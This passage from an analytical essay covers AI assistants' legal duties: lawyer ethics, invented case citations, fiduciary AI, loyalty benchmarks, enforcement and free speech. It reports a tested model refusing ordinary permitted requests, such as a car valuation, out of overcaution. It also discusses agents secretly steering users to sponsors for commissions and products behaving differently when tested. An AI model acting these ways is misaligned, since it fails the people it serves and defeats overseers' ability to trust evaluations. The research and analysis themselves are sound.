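The main weakness of these rules for AI is the word "knowingly", because it is unclear what it would mean for a model to know that a claim is false. Under a better standard in the ABA's comments, lawyers who vouch for a fact themselves, for example in a sworn statement, must either know it is true or believe it after a reasonably diligent inquiry. A company could take similar care over facts its assistant adds, such as a statistic about the cost of evictions, while the tenant would remain responsible for what she says about her own life.

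### Refusing a cause

Rule 1.16 in the American Bar Association's *Client-Lawyer Relationship* requires a lawyer to refuse or drop a client who, despite the lawyer's warnings, wants to use the lawyer's services for a crime or fraud. If the client insists on something the lawyer merely finds repugnant, the lawyer may choose to leave, but a judge can order the lawyer to stay.

The rule also makes withdrawal optional when a lawyer reasonably believes, but may not be sure, that the client is doing something criminal or fraudulent. Minnesota Lawyer (2025) calls this choice inexplicable and says any prudent lawyer would leave at once. The ABA's caution has some merit, because a lawyer's reasonable belief can be wrong and the client may lose help halfway through a case.

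Quintilian's orator had to choose good causes. The Model Rules forbid lawyers from helping with crimes or frauds and from bringing claims with no serious legal basis, but leave most other choices of cause to their consciences. So even the profession with the most detailed rules for persuaders relies on its members' character when they choose causes.

An assistant's developer makes most of these choices in advance for everyone. An assistant's refusal also achieves less than a lawyer's. A lawyer who withdraws may sometimes warn the other side by disowning a document, but a tenant whose assistant refuses to mention a hospital can type the sentence herself.

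### Whether a job can excuse what a decent person would not do

Lawyers' codes permit some conduct that most people would think wrong. In *Zabella v Pakel* (1957), a man sued his former employer over money he had lent the employer years before. By then the employer could afford to pay, but he argued that the time limit for suing had passed, and a federal appeals court in Chicago agreed. Most people would think the employer should have paid. Whether his lawyer did anything wrong is a question about role morality, the idea that a job can permit or require conduct that would otherwise be wrong.

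Charles Fried, a law professor at Harvard, defended such lawyers in "The Lawyer as Friend" (1976). People may give more care to friends and family than to strangers, even when the strangers need it more. Fried thought of a lawyer as a limited-purpose friend who adopts the client's interests in dealings with the law. He did not think this allowed lawyers to lie or to humiliate people, because those are wrongs the lawyer commits personally. If the time limit is unfair, he would blame the legal system.

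The obvious objection is that friendship is mutual and clients pay. But even real friendship wouldn't justify much, since a good friend might tell the employer to repay his debt. Fried's argument is weaker still for AI companies, although some sell their products as friends. The argument depends on a person's freedom to decide whom to care about, and a company that serves hundreds of millions of people, often on both sides of a dispute, has no personal attachments to protect.

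Richard Wasserstrom, a philosopher and lawyer, attacked the lawyer's role in 1975, soon after Watergate, in which many of the wrongdoers were lawyers. He worried that lawyers learn to ignore moral considerations that would matter to anyone else. In one of his examples, a client wants to disinherit a child for opposing the Vietnam War, and the lawyer is expected to draft the will without objecting. Wasserstrom thought this attitude made sense in criminal defense, but that in other work lawyers should be much more willing to judge what they were helping clients do.

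The usual defence of lawyers relies on the adversary system, in which each side has an advocate and a neutral judge or jury decides. The employer's lawyer doesn't have to be fair to the lender, because the lender has a lawyer too. The preamble to the Model Rules includes this condition, allowing lawyers to argue hard and assume that justice is being done when the other side "is well represented".

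The legal philosopher David Luban examined this defence in "The Adversary System Excuse" (1983). He found no good evidence that two one-sided presentations reveal the truth better than an investigation led by a judge, as in much of Europe. He thought the strongest justification for the adversary system was that it works about as well as the alternatives and would be troublesome to replace. He considered this too weak to excuse serious harm to other people, except in criminal defence, where the accused needs protection from the state. His argument is even stronger for AI persuasion, which has no established system that would be troublesome to replace.

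Stephen Pepper, a law professor, offered a different defence in 1986. People often need a lawyer to use their legal rights. If lawyers refused to help with anything they thought immoral, people could often use those rights only in ways lawyers approved of. This worry is fairly mild for lawyers, since a client can usually find another one, but much more serious for AI, because a few developers serve most users. It is a good reason for assistants to help with lawful causes that their developers dislike. It doesn't justify helping a tenant deceive a landlord, because the tenant has no right to do that.

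### When nobody argues the other side

In an ex parte hearing, a court hears only one side, for example because someone needs an emergency order before the other person can be told. Lawyers may usually tell only their client's side of the story, but at these hearings rule 3.3 requires them to tell the judge every important fact they know that would help the judge decide, including facts that hurt the client. *IV. Candor in Ex Parte Proceedings* explains that the judge at such a hearing depends entirely on one lawyer for the facts.

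Much AI persuasion is closer to this hearing than to a trial. A voter who receives a private, personalised message about a candidate may know nothing else about the subject and never see a reply. The landlord is in a better position because he knows when the tenant has paid. He can also ask for proof of her story or have his own assistant look for weaknesses in her letter. With that assistant, each side would have an advocate, but there would still be no neutral judge.

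Requiring full disclosure in every letter would go too far. Landlords expect tenants to argue their own side, and employers don't expect job applicants to list their failures. If an assistant insisted on mentioning every late payment, the tenant would stop using it, while a landlord with a human lawyer could keep sending one-sided letters.

It seems better to ask for more candour when the listener depends more on the persuader. A letter the tenant sends in her own name should be truthful. A campaign chatbot that talks directly to voters should also tell them whom it works for and answer their questions honestly, even when the answers hurt the candidate. The Model Rules don't require this of anyone, but it follows from the reason for the ex parte rule.

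### Lawyers who cited cases that did not exist

The courts have already decided who is responsible when a lawyer's filing contains false information from an AI model. In *Mata v Avianca*, a passenger sued an airline over a knee injury. One of his lawyers used ChatGPT for research, and another signed a filing that cited decisions ChatGPT had invented. The airline's lawyers couldn't find those decisions. In June 2023 Judge Kevin Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000. He saw nothing wrong with using a reliable AI tool, but he blamed the lawyers for failing to check the cases and for standing by them after the court had questioned whether they existed.

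In July 2024, the ABA issued guidance on AI in Formal Opinion 512. Lawyers don't have to be AI experts, but they must reasonably understand the tools they use and check the output as carefully as the task requires. Senior lawyers must set rules for their firms and train their staff. Vaquill AI's guide to the opinion highlights two less familiar points. Lawyers need a client's informed consent before they put confidential information into a tool that learns from it, and they can't charge a client for time spent learning a tool they will use regularly.

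Fines have not stopped lawyers from citing invented cases. In July 2025 Judge Anna Manasco, in Alabama, removed three lawyers from a case over invented citations. She reasoned that if fines and embarrassment worked, there would not be so many earlier incidents. In England, the High Court warned in June 2025 that lawyers who cite fake cases could face contempt proceedings.

In all these cases the lawyers were held responsible for the model's mistake, although they didn't build the model and couldn't change how it worked. This is reasonable, because looking up a case takes a few minutes and the lawyer has promised the court to be accurate. Judges have also held people who represent themselves responsible for the same mistake, which is harsher because many of them can't easily check a legal citation.

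An opponent and a judge caught the invented cases because both had reasons to look them up. If the tenant's assistant invented a law that protected her from eviction, her landlord might believe it without checking.

### Giving legal advice without a licence

American states forbid people to practise law without a licence, and rule 5.5 forbids lawyers to help them do it. What counts as practising law is unclear. A program may usually put a customer's answers into a standard form, but telling the customer which claim to bring, as general AI assistants do every day, looks more like legal advice.

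The company DoNotPay advertised "the world's first robot lawyer". In early 2023 its founder planned to have a chatbot feed arguments through an earpiece to someone contesting a traffic ticket, but he gave up after state bar officials warned him that he could be prosecuted. The Federal Trade Commission later took action against the company over its advertising claims, not over any particular piece of bad advice, because DoNotPay had not tested whether its chatbot worked as well as a human lawyer. In 2025 the Commission finalised an order that required DoNotPay to pay $193,000 and stop making such claims without evidence.

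A lawsuit against OpenAI more closely resembles the situation of the tenant and her landlord. In March 2026 an American subsidiary of the insurer Nippon Life sued OpenAI in a federal court in Illinois. A woman had settled a claim for disability benefits and later tried to reopen it. The insurer says that ChatGPT encouraged her and helped her write many baseless filings, and that it was practising law without a licence. The insurer wants OpenAI to pay the cost of responding to the filings. OpenAI says the suit has no merit.

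The filings were directed at the insurer, so a duty of loyalty to the woman would not give the insurer a claim. Licensing law is a poor substitute because it would make helpful advice from ChatGPT as unlawful as bad advice. Rule 3.1, which forbids lawyers to bring frivolous claims, deals with the harm more directly. A similar duty on developers would require an assistant to tell a user plainly when her case had no legal basis, and to stop drafting motions if she continued anyway.

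### A law firm built on AI

England has tried putting an AI system inside the legal profession. In May 2025 the Solicitors Regulation Authority, which licenses law firms in England and Wales, announced that it had authorised Garfield.Law, the first firm to offer legal services through AI. Garfield helps businesses recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000. It writes letters to debtors, the simplest of which costs £2, and prepares a claim for the small claims court if necessary.

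The regulator asked how Garfield would check its system's work, protect confidential information and avoid conflicts of interest. The system needs the client's approval before each step and may not suggest case law, where language models are especially likely to invent things. Named solicitors are responsible for everything it produces, and the firm must carry the same minimum insurance as any other. A client who loses money because of a mistake therefore knows who is responsible and can expect an insurer to pay.

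Garfield's letters go to people who owe money, many of whom have no lawyer. English solicitors may not mislead or take unfair advantage of anyone, including people who are not their clients, so a debtor who received a misleading letter could report the firm to the regulator. A business can get a very similar letter from ChatGPT, but no solicitor is answerable for it. If that letter threatens costs that no court would award, the debtor can complain only about the business that sent it.

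## Detecting a breach and enforcing the duty

A debtor who gets a misleading letter can show it to somebody, but a traveller whose AI agent chose a hotel for the commission has only a booking confirmation, which looks the same as one from an honest agent. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026) cites trials by Anthropic in which AI agents traded on behalf of employees. The quality of the model affected the prices, but the employees did not notice. People who can't tell a weak agent from a strong one are unlikely to spot a disloyal one, so somebody else has to check for breaches.

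### An auditor's questions

*Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* (Benthall and Shekman, 2023) describes a procedure for companies that owe fiduciary duties and want to automate some of the work. The company answers a series of questions in a fixed order, because each answer affects the next. An auditor can use the same questions to check a finished system.

An auditor checking the pension chatbot that the nurse's bank offers begins with the context, retirement advice, and the rules that apply to it. The auditor then identifies the people the system must serve, who are the savers and not the bank's staff. Next, the auditor assesses what is good for those savers and decides how to combine their interests where they conflict. Trust law requires impartiality in that decision, which permits unequal treatment but not favouritism. The auditor must complete these steps before asking whether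 the chatbot is loyal to the savers' interests and as careful as pension advice requires.

Assessing people's interests is probably the hardest part. Benthall and Shekman warn against inferring them from behaviour alone, since people may want a fiduciary because they can't look after themselves. A chatbot that learned from the nurse's clicks might infer that she wants reassurance. Benthall and Shekman would combine several kinds of evidence with legal standards, such as the prudent investor rule, which ties a trustee's choices to accepted portfolio theory.

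They call the procedure "necessary at best, and never sufficient" for complying with the law. Judges decide afterwards what loyalty required, and no legislature has listed precautions that would guarantee compliance. The procedure is still useful because it produces records. A bank that never wrote down whose interests its chatbot serves will struggle to convince a judge that it put the nurse first.

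### Tests of loyal conduct

In 2023 John Nay used American court opinions to build thousands of labelled examples and test whether language models could recognise fiduciary obligations. He saw early signs of understanding and expected it to improve as models did. The test is now mainly of historical interest. Recognising a breach in a court opinion is a reading skill, and a model that has it can still commit a breach by recommending the sponsored flight.

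*Loyal Agent Evals* (Greenwood, 2026) tested conduct instead. In an April 2026 run, GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model that was old by then, received instructions listing its duties and permissions, such as a $200 limit on each purchase. It then answered 47 requests, 40 from consumers and 7 from businesses. Simple programs checked for specific behaviour, such as asking for confirmation before buying, and another model judged whether the whole answer matched what a loyal agent should have done.

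The model passed 33 of the 40 consumer scenarios and all 7 business ones, and it never skipped a confirmation. In each of the seven scenarios it failed, it refused a legitimate request. When a user asked what a 2018 Honda Civic was worth, the model replied that valuations were outside its authority. It also refused to suggest a restaurant. Greenwood thinks the warnings about duty made it too cautious, and an agent that won't answer ordinary questions also fails the person it works for.

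The model's perfect score on conflicts of interest is much less reassuring than it looks. Only three scenarios tested whether a seller's payment had influenced the model, and a model that failed half of such tests would still pass all three one time in eight. In one scenario, a user wanted the best 65-inch television, and the model passed without making a clear disclosure, though a full answer would have disclosed any affiliated sellers.

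A worse problem occurred in an earlier run, when the program that looked for conflicts passed a scenario for which it had no information about a conflict and recorded "No compensation detected". Greenwood found the error and now marks such cases as not applicable. A regulator who saw only the old pass rate would have mistaken this lack of information for good behaviour.

### Keeping secrets and resisting pressure

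Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a much larger test, LoyalAgent-Bench, which they describe in *Loyal Agents*. It has 10,298 samples, of which they used 1,041 for the final test and most of the rest for training. Its premise is that an agent should not leak its user's secrets to the other side in a negotiation, or let false claims or artificial urgency change its decisions.

To measure leaks, the researchers had another model read the agent's reply and guess the user's private facts. A judge model then scored how much of each fact the guesser had recovered, from 0 to 1. More damaging facts count for more, so the leakage score is

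L = (sum of weight × amount recovered) ÷ (sum of weights).

Suppose someone looking for a flat wants to hide her maximum budget (weight 3), her moving date (weight 2) and the fact that she has no other offers (weight 1). Her agent reveals the budget (scored 1), hints at the date (0.33) and does not disclose the lack of other offers (0). The overall score is (3 × 1 + 2 × 0.33 + 1 × 0) ÷ 6, or 0.61.

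The researchers also trained three small models to do better, rewarding each reply with its usefulness score minus half its leakage. If the reply about the flat scored 0.67 for usefulness, its reward would be about 0.37. An equally useful reply that leaked nothing would get 0.67, and one that said nothing useful would get zero at best. For manipulation, they rewarded models for reaching the decision the genuine evidence supported and for citing that evidence.

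| Model | Leakage | Correct decisions under manipulation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 11.3% | 87.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 19.3% | 84.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, before and after training | 37.0%, then 5.6% | 58.6%, then 71.3% |
| Marin-8B, before and after training | 56.6%, then 13.0% | 51.6%, then 80.5% |
| Qwen3-4B, before and after training | 57.7%, then 19.0% | 53.7%, then 65.7% |

Most of the improvement remained when the researchers used a guesser that the models had not trained against. It doesn't seem to have come from lying. In samples of 500 replies from each model, at most 3.1% contained false or misleading statements, and training made little difference to that rate. Simply telling a model to be loyal was less reliable, since it halved Llama's leakage but slightly increased Claude's.

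Huang and colleagues use "loyalty" to mean something closer to what a lawyer would call confidentiality and care. The opponent in their scenarios is always an outsider, such as a landlord or a dishonest seller, and never the company that runs the agent, so an agent could get a perfect score and still send every user to the hotel that pays its developer.

Training an agent to guard secrets can also make it refuse too much, as in Greenwood's test. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026) compared 13 leading models and found that some withheld information selectively while others refused too often. The remedies it tried reduced leaks but increased excessive refusals, or the reverse.

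### What a passed test does not prove

Greenwood lists several things the test can't detect. A model might become disloyal after 50 exchanges or fail under a deliberate attack. Its training might have rewarded behaviour that conflicts with the contract, and many decisions that are each loyal might together harm a market.

A company can also behave differently when it knows someone is testing its product. Volkswagen's cheating software detected official emissions tests, so researchers at West Virginia University found the excess pollution only by driving the cars on ordinary roads. An AI company could cheat more simply, by submitting its assistant for testing and adding a sentence about sponsors to the system prompt the next day. Inspectors should therefore test through ordinary accounts, without warning, and test again after each update.

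Even unannounced tests of a model's answers can miss a secret profit. If a company takes a forbidden commission on a hotel that is in fact the best choice, the model's recommendation may be the same as it would be without the commission. The evidence is in contracts and payment records, which an official with the power to demand documents can obtain without testing the model.

Financial advice is a sensible place to start, because its regulators already inspect firms' records. *Can ChatGPT Plan Your Retirement?*, by Andrew Lo and Jillian Ross of MIT, named regulatory compliance as one of four challenges for financial advice from language models. Their newer research agenda compares language models with robo-advisers, the older automated investment services. It proposes turning fiduciary standards into "compliance modules" that regulators help to design, according to the abstract reprinted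 in Legal Theory Blog's *Lo & Ross on Large Language Models and Fiduciary Duty* (2026). These modules would presumably check advice before a client sees it.

Most of the work on this agenda remains to be done. In an article from MIT's computer science laboratory, CSAIL, Lo says it would be "a bad mistake at this time" to let AI agents invest independently. Benthall told reporters that the question of who is responsible for AI financial advice is "really unresolved", according to PYMNTS's *MIT Expert Finds Limits in AI's Ability to Offer Financial Advice*.

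### Ten million losses of $2

Suppose an assistant steers 10 million users toward slightly worse products. Each user loses $2, and the company earns $20 million. Nobody sues over $2, and a regulator has a 5% chance of finding out.

If the regulator could only make the company hand over its profit, the company would expect to lose 5% of $20 million, or $1 million, and would keep $19 million on average. To deter the company, the penalty would have to exceed $400 million ($20 million ÷ 0.05), or $40 for every user who lost $2.

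Bad publicity and legal costs would lower that figure, but managers who never expect to get caught may ignore any penalty. Audits are still worth paying for, because if they raised the chance of detection to 50%, a penalty just over $40 million would be enough.

### Suing the company

Lawyers can combine small claims in a class action, in which a few users sue on behalf of everyone. Companies often block this with a clause in their terms of service that requires each user to bring a claim alone in private arbitration. The US Supreme Court upheld such a clause in *AT&T Mobility v Concepcion* (2011), a dispute over about $30 in sales tax on a phone advertised as free.

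A class action also requires the users' claims to be similar. The test that Marks proposes makes this harder to show, because it depends on how people actually rely on an assistant, and 10 million people rely on it in different ways. If a statute presumed a duty for every personal recommendation about money, courts would not have to examine each user's reliance.

People who lost nothing may also be unable to sue. Neither fiduciary law nor Lange requires them to prove a loss, but American federal courts normally hear only people with a concrete injury. In *Thole v U.S. Bank* (2020), two retirees accused the managers of their pension plan of disloyal and careless investing. The Supreme Court ruled by five votes to four that they couldn't sue, because their monthly payments had stayed the same. The court distinguished pension plans like theirs from private trusts, so a user who got the best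 hotel from a secretly paid agent might be able to sue, but that is uncertain.

Even a successful class action would probably not produce $400 million. Juries can add punitive damages to compensation, but the Supreme Court said in 2003 that punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation will seldom be constitutional. If losses are $20 million, compensation plus punitive damages of nine times that amount comes to $200 million, which deters the company only if the chance of detection is above 10%.

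Legislators can make small losses worth suing over by setting minimum damages. Since January 2026, California has let people injured by violations of its companion chatbot law claim at least $1,000 per violation. That law mainly requires operators to tell users they are talking to AI and to respond to signs of suicide risk, so it wouldn't help someone whose assistant steered them to an expensive hotel.

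### Duties that companies accept themselves

Greenwood would avoid the argument over who counts as a fiduciary by having companies promise specific conduct in their contracts. A company might promise, for example, to disclose every payment that could influence a recommendation. Users could then sue for breach of contract, and an auditor would know what to check.

In April 2026 Greenwood checked the consumer terms of Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok, and found that none committed the company to duties of loyalty. The companies mostly told users not to rely on the product for professional advice, and paying for a better plan generally didn't change these terms. Companies that sell software to law firms, by contrast, often agree to act as the firm's confidential agent, because otherwise lawyers might lose the legal protection for their clients' secrets.

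Law firms get these promises because they refuse to buy without them. Consumers rarely read the terms, so they have little bargaining power. Consumer Reports' *A Trust Governance Layer for AI Agents* describes talks about creating market pressure for loyal agents with the GliaNet Alliance, which runs a voluntary fiduciary pledge. Consumer Reports is also working on tests that would show ordinary users whether an agent is loyal, according to its *Defining 'Loyalty' for AI Agents*. A public pledge would have some legal force, because officials could treat breaking it as deception. But a company that expected to break the pledge could decline to make it.

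### Federal and state officials

The Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive business practices without waiting for a user to sue, and a hidden commission is an obvious candidate. It can also demand information from companies it hasn't accused of anything, as it did in September 2025 with seven companies that offer chatbots as companions.

The FTC's main weakness is that it often can't make a company pay much. In 2021 the Supreme Court ended the FTC's long-standing practice of going straight to federal court for orders to repay consumers. The FTC also usually can't fine a company for a first deception unless the company broke a specific rule or an earlier order. A payment the size of DoNotPay's $193,000 would be a small loss for a company that had made $20 million from steering.

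Registration with the commission, as in Senator Warner's draft AI AGENT Act, would let officials know who is responsible before anything goes wrong. But American financial advisers register too, and their public records did not stop many offenders from finding new jobs. Registration would achieve more if registered companies had to hand over the contracts that pay them commissions and accept unannounced tests. The draft's ban on self-serving behaviour seems to require proof of harm to the user, which would make a $2 loss hard to pursue.

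State attorneys general have been more active. *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026) reports that eight states sued OpenAI in October 2026, accusing it of hurting children and deceiving adults. The states relied on ordinary consumer protection laws, so they didn't have to show that OpenAI was anyone's fiduciary.

But each state mostly acts for its own residents. A state with 6% of the 10 million steered users would be suing over $1.2 million in losses, which might not justify a long case against a rich company. States can share the cost by suing jointly. They also face opposition from President Trump, who has warned them not to regulate AI.

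### Loyalty, reasonable care and defective products

Instead of a fiduciary duty, legislators could impose a general duty of care, which would require companies to take reasonable precautions against harm, including harm to people who aren't users. Or they could treat assistants as products, as New Jersey's bill A5607 does. In a typical product liability case, the court asks whether the design was defective, often because a safer one was available, and whether the defect caused an injury.

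Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, which offers chatbots with invented personalities, in Florida. Her 14-year-old son had killed himself after months of conversations with the chatbots. In May 2025 a federal judge let her product liability claims continue as far as they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas its characters expressed. Those claims didn't require Garcia to prove that the company had undertaken to look after her son.

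A duty of loyalty would suit that case less well. Garcia might have argued that the company kept her son talking because it profited from his attention. But her main complaint was that the app was dangerous, and that would be just as serious if the company had earned nothing.

The steering example is the reverse, because courts usually don't let people recover purely financial losses through product liability, and they often restrict negligence claims for these losses too. An assistant that favours sponsors also has no defect in the ordinary sense, because it works as the company intended. A duty of loyalty addresses this directly, because the unauthorised profit is itself the breach. Lawmakers who want to prevent both kinds of harm will need more than one law.

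### New York's ban on flattering children

New York has banned particular behaviour instead of setting general standards. Governor Kathy Hochul signed S9051B on 28 October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026) quotes the law's definition of a covered chatbot, which includes any generative AI system that talks in ordinary language and "provides ongoing, adaptive responses to user inputs". This is broad enough to cover general assistants. Customer service bots and research tools are exempt only if they can't respond on other topics, so a company couldn't avoid the law by calling ChatGPT an office tool.

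From 1 January 2027, companies may not offer 12 kinds of feature to anyone under 18 or anyone whose age they haven't checked. The law firm Fox Rothschild listed several of them when the bill was on its way to the governor. A chatbot may not suggest that it is human, claim a personal or professional relationship with the child, flatter the child, or present its output as personal opinions or emotional appeals.

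New York's ban on flattery goes further than a duty of loyalty in that a flattering answer is enough to breach it. Under Lange's test for disloyal sycophancy, a court would also have to find out why the developer had allowed the flattery. To enforce the ban, an inspector could pose as a 15-year-old, save the conversation and take it to court. The difficult cases will be about where encouragement ends and flattery begins, which a tutor might also find hard to judge with a nervous pupil.

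Age checks create another problem because companies must collect more information to protect people. LaCasse reports in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* that companies must offer several ways to prove age, including one that doesn't use a government ID, and must delete the data afterwards.

The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation. Levy adds that a company could also have to pay damages, shut down the chatbot and destroy data. The law doesn't cover commissions, but it shows how much a penalty can depend on how a court counts violations. A company whose chatbot affected 16,000 children could owe up to $400 million if each child counted as a separate violation, but at most $25,000 if the chatbot's bad design counted as a single violation.

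In February, the legislation-tracking site BillTrack50 summarised what appears to be an earlier version of the bill. That version would have let individuals sue as well as the attorney general, but it covered only users whom the company actually knew to be children. The signed law relies on the attorney general to enforce it, but a company can no longer protect itself by not asking how old its users are.

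Adults get no protection from any of this once a company has checked their age. A companion app can go on flattering the widower.

### Lobbying

New York's governors often negotiate changes to a bill before signing it, which gives companies another chance to weaken it. Governor Kathy Hochul did this in December 2025 with the RAISE Act, a law about catastrophic risks from AI. After heavy lobbying by technology companies, the maximum fine for a first violation fell from $10 million to $1 million.

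This helps explain why the Tech Oversight Project (2026), a campaign group, urged Hochul to sign the chatbot bill "as passed". It said lawmakers, the attorney general and children's advocates, not the industry, had written the bill. More than 20 organisations and over 300 mental health practitioners in New York supported it.

Alex Bores, who sponsored both bills in the state Assembly, was also running for Congress. In November 2025 Leading the Future, a political fund backed by AI investors and OpenAI's president, had named him its first target. The Assembly still passed the chatbot bill unanimously, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill* (2026). Few politicians want to vote against protecting children from chatbots that encourage self-harm. A law that took away the commissions companies earn from adult users would probably meet more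 resistance and attract less public support.

### When the company runs out of money

A penalty deters a company only up to the amount it can pay. Character.AI, once worth over $1 billion, announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026 after facing lawsuits over the deaths of young users, as Futurism reported in "Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy". In early December, a buyer won its platform at auction with a bid of over $32 million, subject to court approval, according to the company's announcement.

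Suppose a company with only $32 million to lose had run the steering scheme. A $400 million penalty would deter it no more than a $32 million one, so the scheme would pay unless the chance of detection was above 62.5%. Anyone with an unpaid claim for damages would normally have to wait behind lenders with collateral and then share what was left.

Much of an AI company's value can also pass to others before anyone brings a claim. In 2024 Google hired Character.AI's founders and licensed its technology, in a deal reportedly worth $2.7 billion, much of which went to the company's shareholders. Lawmakers could require companies that offer companions or advice to carry insurance, as England's legal regulator does with Garfield. They could also let victims sue other businesses that helped design the product or shared in its profits.

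Insurance would not settle what happens to users' conversations, which a bankrupt company can sell. Forty-two attorneys general objected to a sale of Character.AI's chats, according to TechSpot's November report "42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats". Character.AI says it won't transfer the accounts or data of users under 18. Other users' data will move to the buyer with the platform, so the conversations of adults who confided in a chatbot will pass to a company they never chose.

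American bankruptcy law limits the sale of personal data if the company's privacy policy prohibited it, but privacy policies usually allow a transfer when the business changes owners. Trust law is much stricter. A trustee's own creditors can't take property that the trustee holds for a beneficiary, and a new trustee takes over the duties along with the property. Balkin's proposal would similarly let companies share data only with firms that accepted the same duties. Without such a law, Character.AI's adult users have to rely on the attorneys general and the bankruptcy judge.

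## Free speech limits on duties about what an assistant says

When Megan Garcia sued Character.AI over her son's death, the company argued that the First Amendment protected its chatbots' words. Other AI companies will probably make the same argument against any duty that covers what their assistants say. The First Amendment to the US Constitution stops the government from restricting free speech, and it limits courts that award damages as well as legislators. Most duties on a persuader are rules about speech, because a persuader only talks. The First Amendment seldom matters when a trustee sells a house for too little or a surgeon cuts in the wrong place.

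American judges usually apply strict scrutiny, their most demanding test, to laws that single out speech for its subject or message. The government must prove that the law serves a compelling interest and restricts no more speech than necessary, and few laws pass. Laws that discriminate by viewpoint, allowing one opinion on a subject and forbidding the opposite one, almost never survive. A few long-standing categories of speech, including fraud and defamation, are exceptions.

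### Speech between people who are not equals

Balkin tried to deal with this problem in a 2016 article, *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment*. He argued that the Constitution gives its strongest protection to public debate, where people speak as equals and listeners can judge for themselves. A client who relies on a lawyer is not in that position, so the law can punish the lawyer for revealing the client's secrets, even true ones, or for giving incompetent advice. Balkin thought the same reasoning applied to information fiduciaries.

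His argument depends on the relationship, not on a licence, so it could apply to an AI assistant. But it covers only what a company says to people who rely on it and what it does with the information they reveal. It would not justify restricting a campaign chatbot that argues with strangers.

Claudia Haupt, a law professor, gave a different account the same year in *Professional Speech*. She describes a profession as a knowledge community, a group with shared training and methods for deciding what is sound. In her view, a doctor who advises a patient speaks for that community as well as for herself. Patients should therefore be able to sue a doctor whose advice falls outside what the community accepts, she argues, but the state should not be able to make doctors say things the community rejects.

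Haupt's account fits general assistants poorly. A model can repeat what medical textbooks say, but it isn't accountable to the medical profession. A health chatbot's answers would more plausibly count as the profession's speech if doctors reviewed them and took responsibility for them.

### The Supreme Court on professional advice

Christopher Lowe lost his registration as an investment adviser after criminal convictions, including one for taking a client's money. He kept publishing stock market newsletters, and the Securities and Exchange Commission tried to stop him. In *Lowe v. SEC* (1985), the Supreme Court ruled for Lowe because the law on investment advisers exempted genuine publications. Justice Byron White, joined by two colleagues, would have decided the case on free speech grounds. He thought the government could license someone who "takes the affairs of a client personally in hand"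 and uses judgment on that client's behalf, but not someone who offers the same general advice to everyone.

White's test would distinguish the nurse, whose assistant knows her salary and recommends a particular pension, from the student who asks for the state pension age. The test resembles the idea of an undertaking in fiduciary law, but it never became law because most of the justices didn't join his opinion.

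In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the court considered a California law that made licensed pregnancy centres, many of them opposed to abortion, tell clients that the state offered free or cheap abortions. California argued that professional speech deserved less protection. The court disagreed by five votes to four, but recognised two situations in which it does get less. The government may require factual, uncontroversial disclosures in commercial speech, and it may regulate professionals' conduct even if this incidentally affects what they say.

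The U.S. Supreme Court went further in *Chiles v. Salazar*, decided on 31 March 2026. Kaley Chiles, a licensed counsellor in Colorado, had challenged a state law against conversion therapy, which tries to change a young person's sexual orientation or gender identity. She used only conversation, not drugs or physical methods. The court ruled eight to one that the law, as applied to her, discriminated by viewpoint. Under the law, a counsellor could help a gay teenager accept his orientation but could not help him try to change it. The court did not strike down the whole law but sent the case back to the lower courts, saying they had not examined the law strictly enough.

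Colorado had argued that it was regulating treatment that happened to consist of words. Justice Neil Gorsuch replied for the majority that a state can't turn speech into conduct by renaming it. He also pointed out that American psychiatrists once classed homosexuality as a mental disorder. On Colorado's reasoning, a state could then have punished counsellors for telling gay clients that nothing was wrong with them. This is a serious objection to Haupt's account too, because a knowledge community can be wrong for decades. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, who dissented, thought the majority had ignored the fact that Chiles was treating children under a state licence. She thought the state should be able to forbid a treatment that the profession considers harmful.

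### What remains of rules on advice

Gorsuch distinguished Colorado's law from three older kinds of regulation. Licensing laws traditionally set the qualifications a professional needs, not the opinions they may express. Informed consent laws usually require doctors to state facts before a physical procedure that would be an assault without the patient's agreement. Malpractice suits require a patient to prove that bad advice caused an injury, which leaves professionals some room to speak freely.

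Justice Elena Kagan, joined by Justice Sonia Sotomayor, added that a law could regulate what doctors and counsellors say without favouring one opinion over another. She thought such a law might be subject to a less strict test, but the court left that question open.

Critics think the ruling leaves states too little room to regulate what professionals say. A SCOTUSblog commentary asks whether a state could still forbid therapists from advising patients to kill themselves. It probably could, since preventing suicide is about as compelling an interest as a state can have. Bloomberg Government's *Conversion Therapy Ruling Radically Upends Professional Standards* asks whether lawyers might now defend frivolous lawsuits as mere words. That seems less likely, because a lawsuit forces someone else to respond and a court to act. The opposing commentary, Bloomberg Government's *Doctors Can't Be Made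 to Check Their Judgment at Exam Room Door*, accepts that some professionals will be free to say dangerous things, and considers this better than letting officials decide what is true.

The free speech limits on an AI assistant's duties depend largely on whether the assistant does anything besides talk. If an agent books the $220 hotel room, a state can regulate the booking, and any effect on the agent's words is incidental. If the assistant only recommends the room, the state is regulating speech. The Stanford proposal, which applies only when an agent acts for a user, would therefore be easier to defend in court than a duty that covers advice.

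### Whether a chatbot's words are speech

All of this assumes that the First Amendment covers what an AI model writes, which American courts have not settled. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the company cited lawsuits that blamed suicides on an Ozzy Osbourne song and the game Dungeons & Dragons, according to Courthouse News. Garcia's lawyers replied that speech requires a speaker who means something, and cited a 1983 case in which a federal appeals court joked that Blackie the Talking Cat had no right to free speech. The National Constitution Center's *Lawsuit analyzes First Amendment protection for AI chatbots in civil case* reports that the company called this a humorous footnote that did not consider listeners' rights.

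In an order of 21 May 2025, Judge Anne Conway let the company rely on its users' right to receive speech, but said she was "not prepared" to hold that the chatbots' output was speech "at this stage". Dobson Santiago (2026), in *The Listener's First Amendment*, points out that this is odd, because the company could defend its users' right to receive something the judge would not yet call speech. The case settled in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed her decision.

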